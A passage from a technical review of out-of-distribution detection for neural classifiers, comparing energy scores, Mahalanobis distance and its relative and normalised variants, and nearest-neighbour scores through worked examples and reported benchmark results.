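T is a temperature, which "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" recommends leaving at 1. The name comes from physics, where −S is the free energy of a system. Low free energy, and therefore a high energy score S, indicates a familiar input.

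The sum contains the exponential of the largest logit and is at most K times as large as that term, where K is the number of classes. Taking logarithms gives

maxₖ zₖ ≤ S(x; T) ≤ maxₖ zₖ + T log K

As T approaches zero, the energy score approaches the maximum logit. At T = 1, the two scores differ by at most 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, reaching these limits only when all the logits are equal.

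At very high temperatures, S is close to T log K plus the mean of the logits. T log K is the same for every input, so the score ranks inputs by their mean logit, which is a poor way to separate ID from OOD. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID and OOD inputs often have similar mean logits, while ID inputs have a higher top logit and lower remaining ones. In the multi-label tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, the average logit had AUROCs of 47.9% and 55.5%, close to chance. This probably explains why Liu and colleagues saw FPR95 get worse as they raised T from 1 to 1,000, although a high temperature had helped ODIN. ODIN's score at high T depends on the top logit minus the mean, so it still uses the higher top logit of ID inputs.

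The link to MSP takes one line. MSP is the exponential of the top logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so its logarithm is

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score (at T = 1)

The log of the softmax score is the maximum logit minus the energy score, so adding the same number to every logit leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues note that both terms tend to be higher for in-distribution (ID) inputs, so the subtraction removes evidence that each provides. They illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number, both scored by a network trained on CIFAR-10. The softmax scores are 1.0 and 0.99, whereas the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. Since log 0.99 is about −0.01, the house number's maximum logit is about 7.10. The maximum logit would therefore separate this pair just as well as energy. The two differ noticeably only when the network spreads its probability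 over several classes.

Here are all three scores for the two-class example:

| Input | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (8, 3) | 0.993 | 8 | 8.007 |
| Off-axis | (8, 3) | 0.993 | 8 | 8.007 |
| Ambiguous | (5.5, 5.5) | 0.500 | 5.5 | 6.193 |
| Weak | (5, 0) | 0.993 | 5 | 5.007 |
| Half-length | (4, 1.5) | 0.924 | 4 | 4.079 |

With a threshold of 7, energy flags the weak input, which MSP scored as highly as the typical one. The ambiguous input moves from last place to third, because two moderately large logits raise the energy score more than one does. The off-axis input still gets the same score as the typical input, because their logits are the same.

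### Where the extra information comes from

The toy network makes energy look better than it would in most real two-class networks. Both logits differ by 3 between its typical and weak inputs, and ordinary training does little to encourage such a shared shift. *The Z-loss* (2016) points out that the gradient of the softmax loss with respect to the logits sums to zero, so a training step that raises the correct logit lowers the others by the same total.

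The mean logit depends on the features h only through the sum of the rows of W, the last layer's weight matrix. Plain gradient descent never changes that sum, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, pulls it towards zero. The mean logit of a network trained this way therefore stays nearly constant across inputs. Optimisers such as Adam can change the sum because they rescale the step for each weight separately. If a two-class network's logits always sum to zero, energy depends only on the gap between them and ranks inputs exactly as MSP does.

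With three or more classes, energy can still improve on MSP without any common shift. Shifting each set of logits from the earlier temperature scaling example, (10, 8, 0) and (10, 7, 7), to a mean of zero gives (4, 2, −6) and (2, −1, −1). MSP still scores the second set higher, but energy scores the first higher, by 4.13 to 2.09, because its top logit is further above the mean. Much of what energy adds in a real network therefore probably comes from the distant classes, whose tiny probabilities hardly affect MSP. That would also explain why the probability-matching score of Hendrycks and colleagues did as well as the maximum logit.

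The shift common to all logits may not vanish completely. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) found that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits of a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. Such a shift changes the energy score but doesn't indicate whether the image belongs to a new class.

### A much lower FPR95 and nearly the same AUROC

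Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP on a WideResNet, a wide convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10:

| OOD test set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
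| LSUN, resized | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Mean | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

The mean FPR95 fell by 18 points, while the mean AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN. This is possible because FPR95 uses only the point where the detector accepts 95% of ID images, whereas AUROC averages over every acceptance rate.

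On Textures, energy accepts fewer OOD images than MSP at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, yet its AUROC is 3.3 points lower, so it must accept more of them at other thresholds. AUROC is an average over all CIFAR-10 acceptance rates, and rates above 95% make up only a twentieth of it. In that range, MSP already accepts at least 59% of the textures, so energy can accept at most 41 points more, which lowers AUROC by at most 2 points. The rest of the loss must come from stricter thresholds, so some textures must have very high energy scores and outrank CIFAR-10 images that MSP ranks above them.

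The gain in FPR95 comes from the low end of the ranking, where the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images determine the threshold. Under MSP, these are mostly images for which the network splits its probability between classes. Energy ranks such images higher, as it did with the ambiguous input, so the threshold can be stricter and fewer OOD images are accepted. On this network, an operator who must accept nearly all ID images would prefer energy, but one who can tolerate rejecting many of them might prefer MSP if the unfamiliar images resemble textures.

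On CIFAR-100 the advantage was smaller and varied more across the test sets. The mean FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, but about three quarters of that improvement came from cropped LSUN, where FPR95 dropped from 66.54% to 35.32%. FPR95 rose slightly on SVHN, but AUROC improved on all six sets, by four points on average.

### Does energy follow the density of the inputs?

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer energy. They describe energy scores as "provably aligned with the density of inputs", where the density at x measures how likely the training distribution is to produce inputs near x. On this view, an ideal detector flags low-density inputs. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats the claim, and Wu, Ye and colleagues still derive energy as a substitute for the negative log-density in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution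 Detection* (2024).

The derivation appears in Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, and has three steps:

1. Define a joint density of inputs and classes from the logits, p(x, k) = exp(zₖ)/Z, where the constant Z makes the total equal one.
2. Sum over the classes to get a density of inputs alone, p(x) = Σₖ exp(zₖ)/Z.
3. Take logarithms, which gives log p(x) = energy score − log Z.

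Dividing the joint density by p(x) gives the ordinary softmax, so the construction is consistent with the classifier. Since the normalizing constant Z is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy is equivalent to ranking them by p(x). But the derivation only defines p(x) from the logits, so any link between p(x) and the density of the actual data would have to come from training.

No proof that uses only the classifier's training loss can show that the energy score follows the data density. For an input with true class y, cross-entropy is the energy score minus the logit z_y. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that adding any function g(x) to all the logits leaves this loss unchanged. The energy score, however, changes by g(x). If g(x) is minus twice the energy score, every probability, prediction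 and loss value stays the same, but the energy score changes sign and an AUROC of 92% becomes 8%.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a less artificial counterexample, and Li is also an author of the energy paper. They assume that each class has a Gaussian distribution with the same spread. Take two equally common classes on a line, with means 2 and −2 and variance 1. These two pairs of logits give identical, correct class probabilities:

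- Quadratic: −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2
- Linear: 2x − 2 and −2x − 2

The two sets of logits differ by −x²/2, which is the same for both classes. With the quadratic logits, the energy score equals the log-density plus a constant, so it falls from about 0 at x = 2 to −32 at x = 10. With the linear logits, the kind that a network's last layer produces from its features, it rises from about 2 to 18 between the same points. A point far from both classes then scores as much more familiar than a point at the centre of one.

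Liu and colleagues' second argument is based on how training changes the logits. Each gradient step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. They reason that the correct logit dominates the energy score, so training raises the score of ID data overall.

One can check this by treating the logits as free to move. A small step then changes the energy score in proportion to

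p_y − Σₖ pₖ²

This change is never negative when the correct class has the highest probability, because the sum of squares cannot exceed the largest probability. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the change is +0.14 if the first class is correct, but −0.16 if the second is, so the step then lowers the score. Since a trained network classifies most of its training images correctly, the argument is sound for most of the training set, although the change shrinks to zero as p_y approaches 1. But the argument covers only training images. All inputs share the network's weights, so the same steps can also raise the scores of unfamiliar images, and the argument does not show that those scores rise less.

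Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that standard training still aligns energy with density, even though the loss doesn't require it. They leave the cause open but suggest that stochastic gradient descent may favour functions with small gradients. But when they added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-100 images, the density implied by an ordinary classifier's logits was higher for the noisy images than for the real ones.

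To fit p(x), Grathwohl and colleagues added a term to the classification loss that raises the energy score on real images and lowers it on images sampled from the model. If energy worked because it approximated the density, this network should detect OOD inputs better than an ordinary one. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD test set, its log-density had an AUROC of only 67%. Liu and colleagues report 91% for the energy score of a plain classifier, and Grathwohl and colleagues report 93% for the MSP of their own plain classifier. Models built to estimate density directly can do much worse. Glow, an image generator that computes an exact density, had an AUROC of 5% because it gave most SVHN images a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

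Morteza and Li tested the density idea in feature space instead. Their score, GEM, equals the log-density of the features if each class is Gaussian with the same spread. GEM did better than energy on CIFAR-100, with a mean FPR95 of 57.03% against 73.60%, but worse on CIFAR-10, with 37.21% against 33.01%. The evidence for energy is therefore its detection results, which density alignment does not explain.

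Liu and colleagues also propose retraining the network to separate the energy scores of ID images from those of known outliers, but this variant is no longer post-hoc. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal score after such training is a linear function of the probability that an input came from the ID data rather than the outliers. This score therefore depends on the chosen outliers and is still not the density of the ID data.

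### Large features and distant inputs

The logit of class k is the product of three quantities plus a bias:

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θₖ + bₖ

Here ‖wₖ‖ is the length of the class's weight vector, ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector, and θₖ is the angle between them. A high top logit can therefore mean that the feature vector points in the direction of a known class, or just that it is long. The half-length input points in the same direction as the typical one, but its energy score is 4.079 instead of 8.007. Its MSP falls much less, from 0.993 to 0.924.

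A small feature norm is often a useful sign that an image is out of distribution, since an image that activates few of the learned features probably lacks what the network was trained to find. But a faint or partly hidden object from a known class could also produce a small norm. A strong pattern that fills the image could activate a few features heavily, which may be why some textures received such high energy scores. Several later methods clip or rescale the features before computing energy, partly to control such cases.

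The weight norms and biases also differ between classes, so some classes have larger logits than others on ordinary ID images. *TriScore* (2026) argues that in raw energy, these fixed offsets can be mistaken for evidence about the input. It subtracts each class's average logit, measured on ID images, before computing energy and combining it with other signals.

The dependence on size matters most far from the training data. Liu and colleagues cite Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks as a reason to replace MSP, but the same argument applies to energy. When an input is scaled by a large enough factor α, each logit changes linearly with α. The energy score is at least as large as the top logit, so if any logit has a positive slope, the score grows without limit. If all the slopes are negative, the score falls and energy detects the input as out-of-distribution. In a network whose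 logits sum to a constant, however, the slopes sum to zero, so the largest is positive in almost every direction.

In the earlier example with logits 2α and 1.9α + 5, the energy score is about 200 at α = 100 and 400 at α = 200. Unlike MSP, which cannot exceed 1 and is also close to 1 for familiar images, the energy score has no upper limit. A sufficiently distant input therefore scores higher than every training image, and any threshold that accepts familiar images will also accept it.

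## How does Mahalanobis distance detect novelty, and when does its Gaussian model fail?

MSP, the maximum logit and energy give the off-axis input the same score as the typical one, because the two inputs have identical logits. Only a score that uses the features themselves can separate them. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, relative to how much those features normally vary.

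### Distance to the nearest class mean

The basic method has three steps, and the first two need only one pass over the training set:

1. Average the features of the training images in each class k. The result is the class mean μₖ.
2. Subtract from each training image's features the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix C of what remains. C records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. All classes share this one matrix.
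3. For a new input with features h, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

S(x) = −minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a more familiar input. If the features vary independently, the squared distance is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. A deviation of 3 therefore adds more to the distance in a feature that rarely varies that much than in one that often does. If two features normally rise and fall together, C⁻¹ also increases the distance for an input where one is high and the other is low.

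In the two-class example, class A has the nearest mean for every input except the ambiguous one, which is equally far from both:

| Input | Contributions of the three features | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 6.25 + 6.25 + 0 | 12.5 |
| Weak | 9 + 9 + 0 | 18 |
| Half-length | 16 + 2.25 + 1 | 19.25 |
| Off-axis | 0 + 0 + 36 | 36 |

The off-axis input is now the least familiar of the five. The ambiguous input, which MSP ranked last, comes second because the score depends on the distance to the nearest class and not on the distance to the next nearest.

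Mahalanobis distance also detects the remote inputs on which MSP and energy fail. Once an input to a ReLU network is scaled up far enough, its features change linearly with the scaling factor α. Unless the features become constant, the squared distance eventually grows in proportion to α², so the score falls without limit.

### The link to linear discriminant analysis

Lee and colleagues based their score on linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance matrix. If πₖ is the share of inputs that belong to class k, the log of πₖ times the density of class k at h is

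μₖᵀC⁻¹h − ½ μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ − ½ hᵀC⁻¹h + constant

The first three terms form an ordinary logit, in which C⁻¹μₖ is the weight vector and the second and third terms are the bias. The term −½ hᵀC⁻¹h is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it. LDA therefore produces class probabilities of the same form as a network's last layer. The Mahalanobis score keeps the quadratic term. In the discussion of energy, this term made the quadratic logits follow the density, while the linear logits, which lacked it, rose far from both classes.

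From this match, Lee and colleagues infer that a softmax network's features might also be Gaussian. The inference is weak, because many other distributions lead to the same class probabilities. As further evidence, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and matched the softmax's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But that accuracy depends only on which mean is nearest, while a detector also depends on how quickly each class's density falls with distance from its mean.

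Even if the features are exactly Gaussian, the score is optimal only against certain kinds of novelty. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) presents a theorem that the nearest-class distance is optimal when OOD features are spread uniformly. Donuts don't meet this condition, since they probably sit close to the bagels in feature space. The theorem is also slightly too strong, because it treats the distance as equivalent to the density of the training data, which sums over all the classes. An input at squared distance 13 from two equally common classes has a higher density than one at 12.5 from a single class and far from the rest, yet the score treats it as more novel. Morteza and Li's GEM avoids this by summing over the classes. The difference matters little when the classes are far apart.

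### The original system and its tuning data

The results that made the method well known used two additions to it. The first, an input perturbation like ODIN's, shifts every pixel by a small ε in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class.

The second addition computes the distance at several layers. Lee and colleagues took the output of each block of the network, averaged each feature map over its spatial positions, and fitted class means and one covariance matrix for each block. The final score is a weighted sum of the layers' scores, with weights from a logistic regression trained to separate ID examples from other inputs.

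These are the results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD data:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.53% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 13.45% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features only | 45.49% | 93.92% |
| With input perturbation | 7.74% | 98.30% |
| With several layers | 8.55% | 98.37% |
| With both | 3.58% | 99.14% |

The plain score beats MSP but falls well short of ODIN. It is the only Mahalanobis variant in the table with nothing to tune. For the others, Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset they then tested on. ODIN had the same advantage, so the comparison with it is fair, but the 99.14% is for a detector tuned using house-number images labelled as OOD.

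Lee and colleagues also tuned the system without any OOD images, using adversarial images instead. They made these with the attack that ODIN's perturbation reverses. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell sharply:

| OOD data | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | Full Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD images | Full Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.5% | 93.9% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
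| Tiny ImageNet | 77.2% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| LSUN | 75.8% | 85.6% | 98.2% | 82.3% |

The adversarially tuned system still beats MSP on all three sets. Lee and colleagues say it also outperforms ODIN tuned on OOD images, but on this network it does so only for Tiny ImageNet, by 0.3 points.

The choice of test images may also have helped the multi-layer version. Lee and colleagues used the resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images from ODIN's tests, which have visible artefacts. They found that earlier layers often distinguished these two sets from in-distribution images better than the final features did. Early layers respond to edges and fine texture, so they may have partly detected the resizing. Most later work uses only the penultimate features, and from here on "Mahalanobis distance" means that single-layer version.

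### Where the Gaussian model breaks down

When Zhang and colleagues re-tested the single-layer score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its AUROC on near-OOD images was 55.44%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

One problem is that the covariance matrix C is hard to estimate. Lee and colleagues' ResNet has 512 penultimate features, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a covariance matrix computed from one class would have no inverse. C therefore has to be shared across classes, whether or not they really have the same covariance. Sharing helps, but for ResNet-50's 2,048 features C still has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Inverting it magnifies errors in the directions with the least variance. If the true variance in one direction is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005, every squared deviation in that direction counts twice as much as it should.

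*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, lists this sensitivity as a main limitation of the method, along with its assumption that the data form a roughly elliptical cloud. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the covariance matrix raised the mean AUROC on near-OOD data from 68.78% to 79.83% with a ResNet-18.

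Classes may also differ in spread, and a shared covariance then makes the detector accept too many inputs around tight classes and reject too many around broad ones. Suppose the features have variance 1 in class A and variance 9 in class B, with equally many images in each, so that the shared variance is 5. An input that differs from a class mean by 5 in one feature only gets a squared distance of 5 for either class, although it is five standard deviations from the mean for A and only 1.7 for B.

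Variation unrelated to class causes a different failure. Over the training set, the average squared distance from an image to its own class mean equals the number of features, whatever their distribution. In a network with 1,024 features, a normal image therefore has a squared distance of about 1,024, and random variation in irrelevant features can hide a clear anomaly in a relevant one.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) showed this with a simulation in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Their two classes had 1,024 independent features and differed only in the first. The OOD inputs were eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in that feature and had ordinary values in the other 1,023.

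A shift of eight standard deviations in the first feature adds 64 to the squared distance. But the squared distances of ID inputs vary around 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so they overlap with those of the shifted inputs. A normal approximation predicts an AUROC of about 83%, and Ren and colleagues measured 83.13%, whereas a detector using only the first feature would have made almost no mistakes.

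A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 showed a similar pattern, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the OOD images lay clearly further from the class means than the ID images. In the remaining directions, which contributed a large part of the total distance, the two groups were about equally far away. The AUROC was 75%.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues correct for irrelevant variation by fitting one more Gaussian, to all the training features regardless of class. If μ₀ is its mean and C₀ its covariance matrix, the relative Mahalanobis distance is

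minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)

The formula follows from a likelihood ratio. A Gaussian's log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance, so the log of the ratio of the class-k density to the background density is a constant minus half the difference between the two squared distances. A low relative distance means that some class's Gaussian fits the features much better than the background Gaussian, which is fitted to all the training data.

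In the two-class example, the background mean is (5.5, 5.5, 1), halfway between the classes. Along the line from A to B, the background variance is 13.5, with 1 from within the classes and 12.5 from the difference between their means. In every direction perpendicular to that line, the background has the same variance as the classes.

| Input | Distance to nearest class | Distance to background | Relative distance |
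|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| Weak | 18 | 18.93 | −0.93 |
| Off-axis | 36 | 36.93 | −0.93 |
| Half-length | 19.25 | 16.36 | 2.89 |
| Ambiguous | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The weak and off-axis inputs again get the same score as the typical one. Both differ from it only in directions perpendicular to the line between the classes, where the two Gaussians have the same centre and spread, so the subtraction removes the whole deviation. The correction is meant to remove harmless variation in brightness or background, but the formula cannot distinguish such variation from a new kind of object that activates the same features.

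The same cancellation happens in real networks. C₀ is C plus the covariance of the class means, so after rescaling by C the two Gaussians differ in at most K − 1 directions for K classes, or nine for a ten-class network, however many features it has. These same directions determine LDA's class probabilities, so the relative distance contains no information about h beyond those probabilities.

The relative distance uses that information differently from MSP. An input with features (10.5, 0.5, 1) has a logit gap of 10, twice the gap at the mean of class A. Its MSP is 0.99995, but its relative distance is 8.8, so the correction can flag an input because its logit gap is unusually large.

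Ren and colleagues focused on near-OOD tests. The genomics test uses 250-base DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and 60 new ones. CLINC consists of user requests, some with intents that the network was not trained on. BERT is a pretrained language model.

| Network | ID and OOD data | Plain AUROC | Relative AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
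| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Convolutional network | Genomics | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Genomics | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | CLINC | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

The correction helps most where the plain distance is weak. The relative distance improves on MSP by much less, at most 2.5 points in this table, as one might expect of a score restricted to the directions that separate the classes. On the fine-tuned vision transformer and on CLINC, the plain distance is slightly better than the relative one. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant features. Without fine-tuning, the same vision transformer's AUROC was 67.19% with the plain distance and 79.91% with the relative one.

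The genomics network also shows that better classification can make the plain distance worse at detecting novelty. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.19% to 53.10%. The relative distance improved with accuracy, then levelled off.

A simpler alternative is to sum the distance over only the directions with the largest variance. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, summing over 76 directions reached 79.72%, close to the relative distance. But Ren and colleagues found that 76 was best by trying every possible cut-off, whereas the relative distance has nothing to tune.

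### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the features

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) starts from the observation that a more accurate network trained on ImageNet can be worse at detecting OOD images with the Mahalanobis score. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, classifies 87.1% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, yet with this score it accepted 58.2% of NINCO's OOD images at the usual threshold. A ViT-B trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation, has a lower accuracy of 84.5% but accepted only 31.3%.

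Müller and Hein traced the difference to the feature norm ‖h‖. In a Gaussian with 1,024 features, random deviations largely average out, so the lengths of vectors from one class should cluster tightly around a single value. They sampled artificial features from the fitted model and compared them with the real ones. SwinV2-B's real features varied far more in length than the sampled ones, both within and between classes. The augreg ViT's features behaved roughly as the model predicts.

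Two further checks tested the assumptions directly. The first, a quantile plot, compares the sorted values of the features along one direction with those expected from a Gaussian. SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another vision transformer, had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce in the three directions that Müller and Hein plotted. The second check compares each class's variance with the shared variance, averaging the squared relative difference over classes and directions. SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the augreg ViT 0.05. The square roots of these scores give the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared one, about 50% in SwinV2-B and 22% in the augreg ViT.

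In SwinV2-B, inputs with short feature vectors also tended to get small distances, whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the features of all the NINCO images by a constant and leaving the ID features unchanged. The detector rejected every OOD image when the features were doubled and accepted every one when they were halved. It also accepted them all when the constant was zero, which gave every OOD image the same feature vector.

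That last result follows from the number of features. Normal images have an average squared distance of about 1,024 from their class means, so the threshold can be near or above that value. The detector accepts the zero vector if the squared distance from the origin to any class mean is within the threshold. This does not happen in the toy network, because the origin is at a squared distance of 77 from both means, while normal inputs average 3.

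Short feature vectors are common for images with little content, such as a plain black square. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 kinds of synthetic image as "unit tests" that any detector should pass. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. They found that the Mahalanobis score failed 10 of the 17 tests on SwinV2-B and 14 on a ViT pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions.

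A related failure may occur outside image classification. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on altered recordings of brain activity. The Mahalanobis distance detected resampling and shuffled channels better than other classifier-based scores did, but it was consistently worse than chance at detecting high-pass filtering. The filtered recordings must therefore have tended to lie closer to the class means than the originals. One possible cause is that removing the slow part of the signal shortened the feature vectors.

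Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The method requires no tuning. It normalises the training and test features in the same way, recomputes the class means and covariance matrix from the normalised training features, and then applies the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

After normalisation, the quantile plots for SwinV2-B and DeiT3 moved closer to a Gaussian. The variance measure fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3, and stayed at 0.05 for the augreg ViT. The fit is still approximate, because vectors of length one all lie on a sphere and so cannot be exactly Gaussian. Even a close match in three plots would not prove that 1,024 features are jointly Gaussian.

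Normalisation also spreads the ID images that SwinV2-B's detector wrongly rejects across more classes, from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 to 728. Rejecting 5% of the 50,000 validation images at random would cover only about 920 classes, not the 1,000 that Müller and Hein take as the ideal. Against that baseline, normalisation closes about a third of the gap, and some classes still account for more than their share of the rejections.

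### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets. Here is the mean FPR95 for a selection of networks:

| Network | Plain | Normalised | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
| DeiT3-B, pretrained | 39.8% | 32.5% | 37.9% | 32.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained | 25.0% | 21.0% | 25.9% | 24.4% |
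| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 54.2% | 38.2% | 47.0% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% | 63.7% |
| Mean of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Normalisation improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks. The mean reduction was 7.6 points, or about 6.6 without the ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. The mean AUROC rose less, from 89.1% to 91.2%.

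The two augreg networks in the table have the same architecture and were fine-tuned on ImageNet from the same pretrained network, but with different learning rates and augmentations. The augreg2 version classifies slightly better, yet its FPR95 with the plain distance is more than twice as high. Whether the Gaussian model fits can therefore depend on fine-tuning choices that someone who downloads the network may know nothing about.

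On NINCO alone, normalising the features lowered the mean FPR95 from 53.8% to 42.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 49.2% to 43.2% for the relative distance. Subtracting the background distance therefore makes hardly any difference on NINCO once the features are normalised.

Much of the improvement on natural photographs, including NINCO's, is more likely to come from a better-fitting covariance matrix than from detecting images with short feature vectors. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images, including those in NINCO, often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. The change in how the detector treats short vectors matters most for blank and synthetic images.

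### The cost of ignoring length

Dividing the feature vectors of the typical and half-length inputs by their lengths gives (0.93, 0.35, 0.12) for both. Mahalanobis++ therefore gives them the same score for any class means and covariance matrix, although the plain distance separated them by 19.25 and energy ranked the half-length input last. The weak, ambiguous and off-axis inputs point in other directions, so they still differ from the typical input after normalisation. *MahaVar* (2026) adds the variance of the distances to the different class means to Mahalanobis++, but no score computed only from normalised features can recover the lost length.

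How much this matters depends on whether the feature vectors of real OOD inputs point in the same direction as a known class and differ only in length. The synthetic images suggest that many do not. After normalisation, none of the 17 unit tests failed on SwinV2-B, the CLIP network or ConvNeXtV2-B, so those images must differ from the known classes in direction as well. Ignoring length is also the right response when a faint or partly hidden object of a known class produces a short vector.

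The main evidence against normalisation comes from ordinary ResNets. On ResNet-50, it lowered the FPR95 on near-OOD data from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far-OOD data from 32.2% to 43.0%. On ResNet-101, the near-OOD figure fell from 73.1% to 58.7% and the far-OOD figure rose from 27.7% to 33.4%. Feature length probably helps these networks identify plainly different images, and normalisation discards it. Averaged over the 44 networks, however, far-OOD FPR95 fell from 29.1% to 23.0%. Normalising is therefore a sensible default for the Mahalanobis score, though convolutional ResNets and augreg transformers are worth checking separately.

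## What changes when the Gaussian model is replaced by nearest neighbours?

The Mahalanobis score works badly when the training features don't fit its Gaussian model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed keeping the training features and measuring how far a new input's features are from the closest ones. Their normality test on each class's features rejected the Gaussian model at the 5% level. With enough data, such a test rejects the model even when the departures from it are trivial, so the detection results are better evidence for their method.

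### The distance to the k-th neighbour

The deep nearest-neighbour score, KNN, takes three steps:

1. Run every training image through the network, divide its penultimate features by their length, and store the result.
2. Divide the features of the new input by their length in the same way, which gives ĥ.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from ĥ to every stored vector and take the k-th smallest, rₖ.

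S(x) = −rₖ(ĥ)

The formula uses neither class labels nor OOD examples. Two unit vectors separated by an angle θ are √(2 − 2 cos θ) apart, so ranking neighbours by distance gives the same order as ranking them by angle.

Other papers use the name KNN more loosely. *Catalyst* (2026), for example, describes it as the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours, without normalisation. Sun and colleagues found that the mean distance and the distance to the k-th neighbour perform about equally well, but normalisation can matter a great deal.

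The k-th distance serves as a rough estimate of density. Imagine a ball around ĥ that is just large enough to contain k of the n stored vectors. It holds a share k/n of the training data, and dividing that share by the ball's volume estimates the density there. With m features, vectors of length one lie on a surface of m − 1 dimensions, so for a small ball

estimated density = k / (c · n · rₖ^(m−1))

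where c is a constant. Since k, n and m are the same for every input, a larger rₖ always means a lower estimated density.

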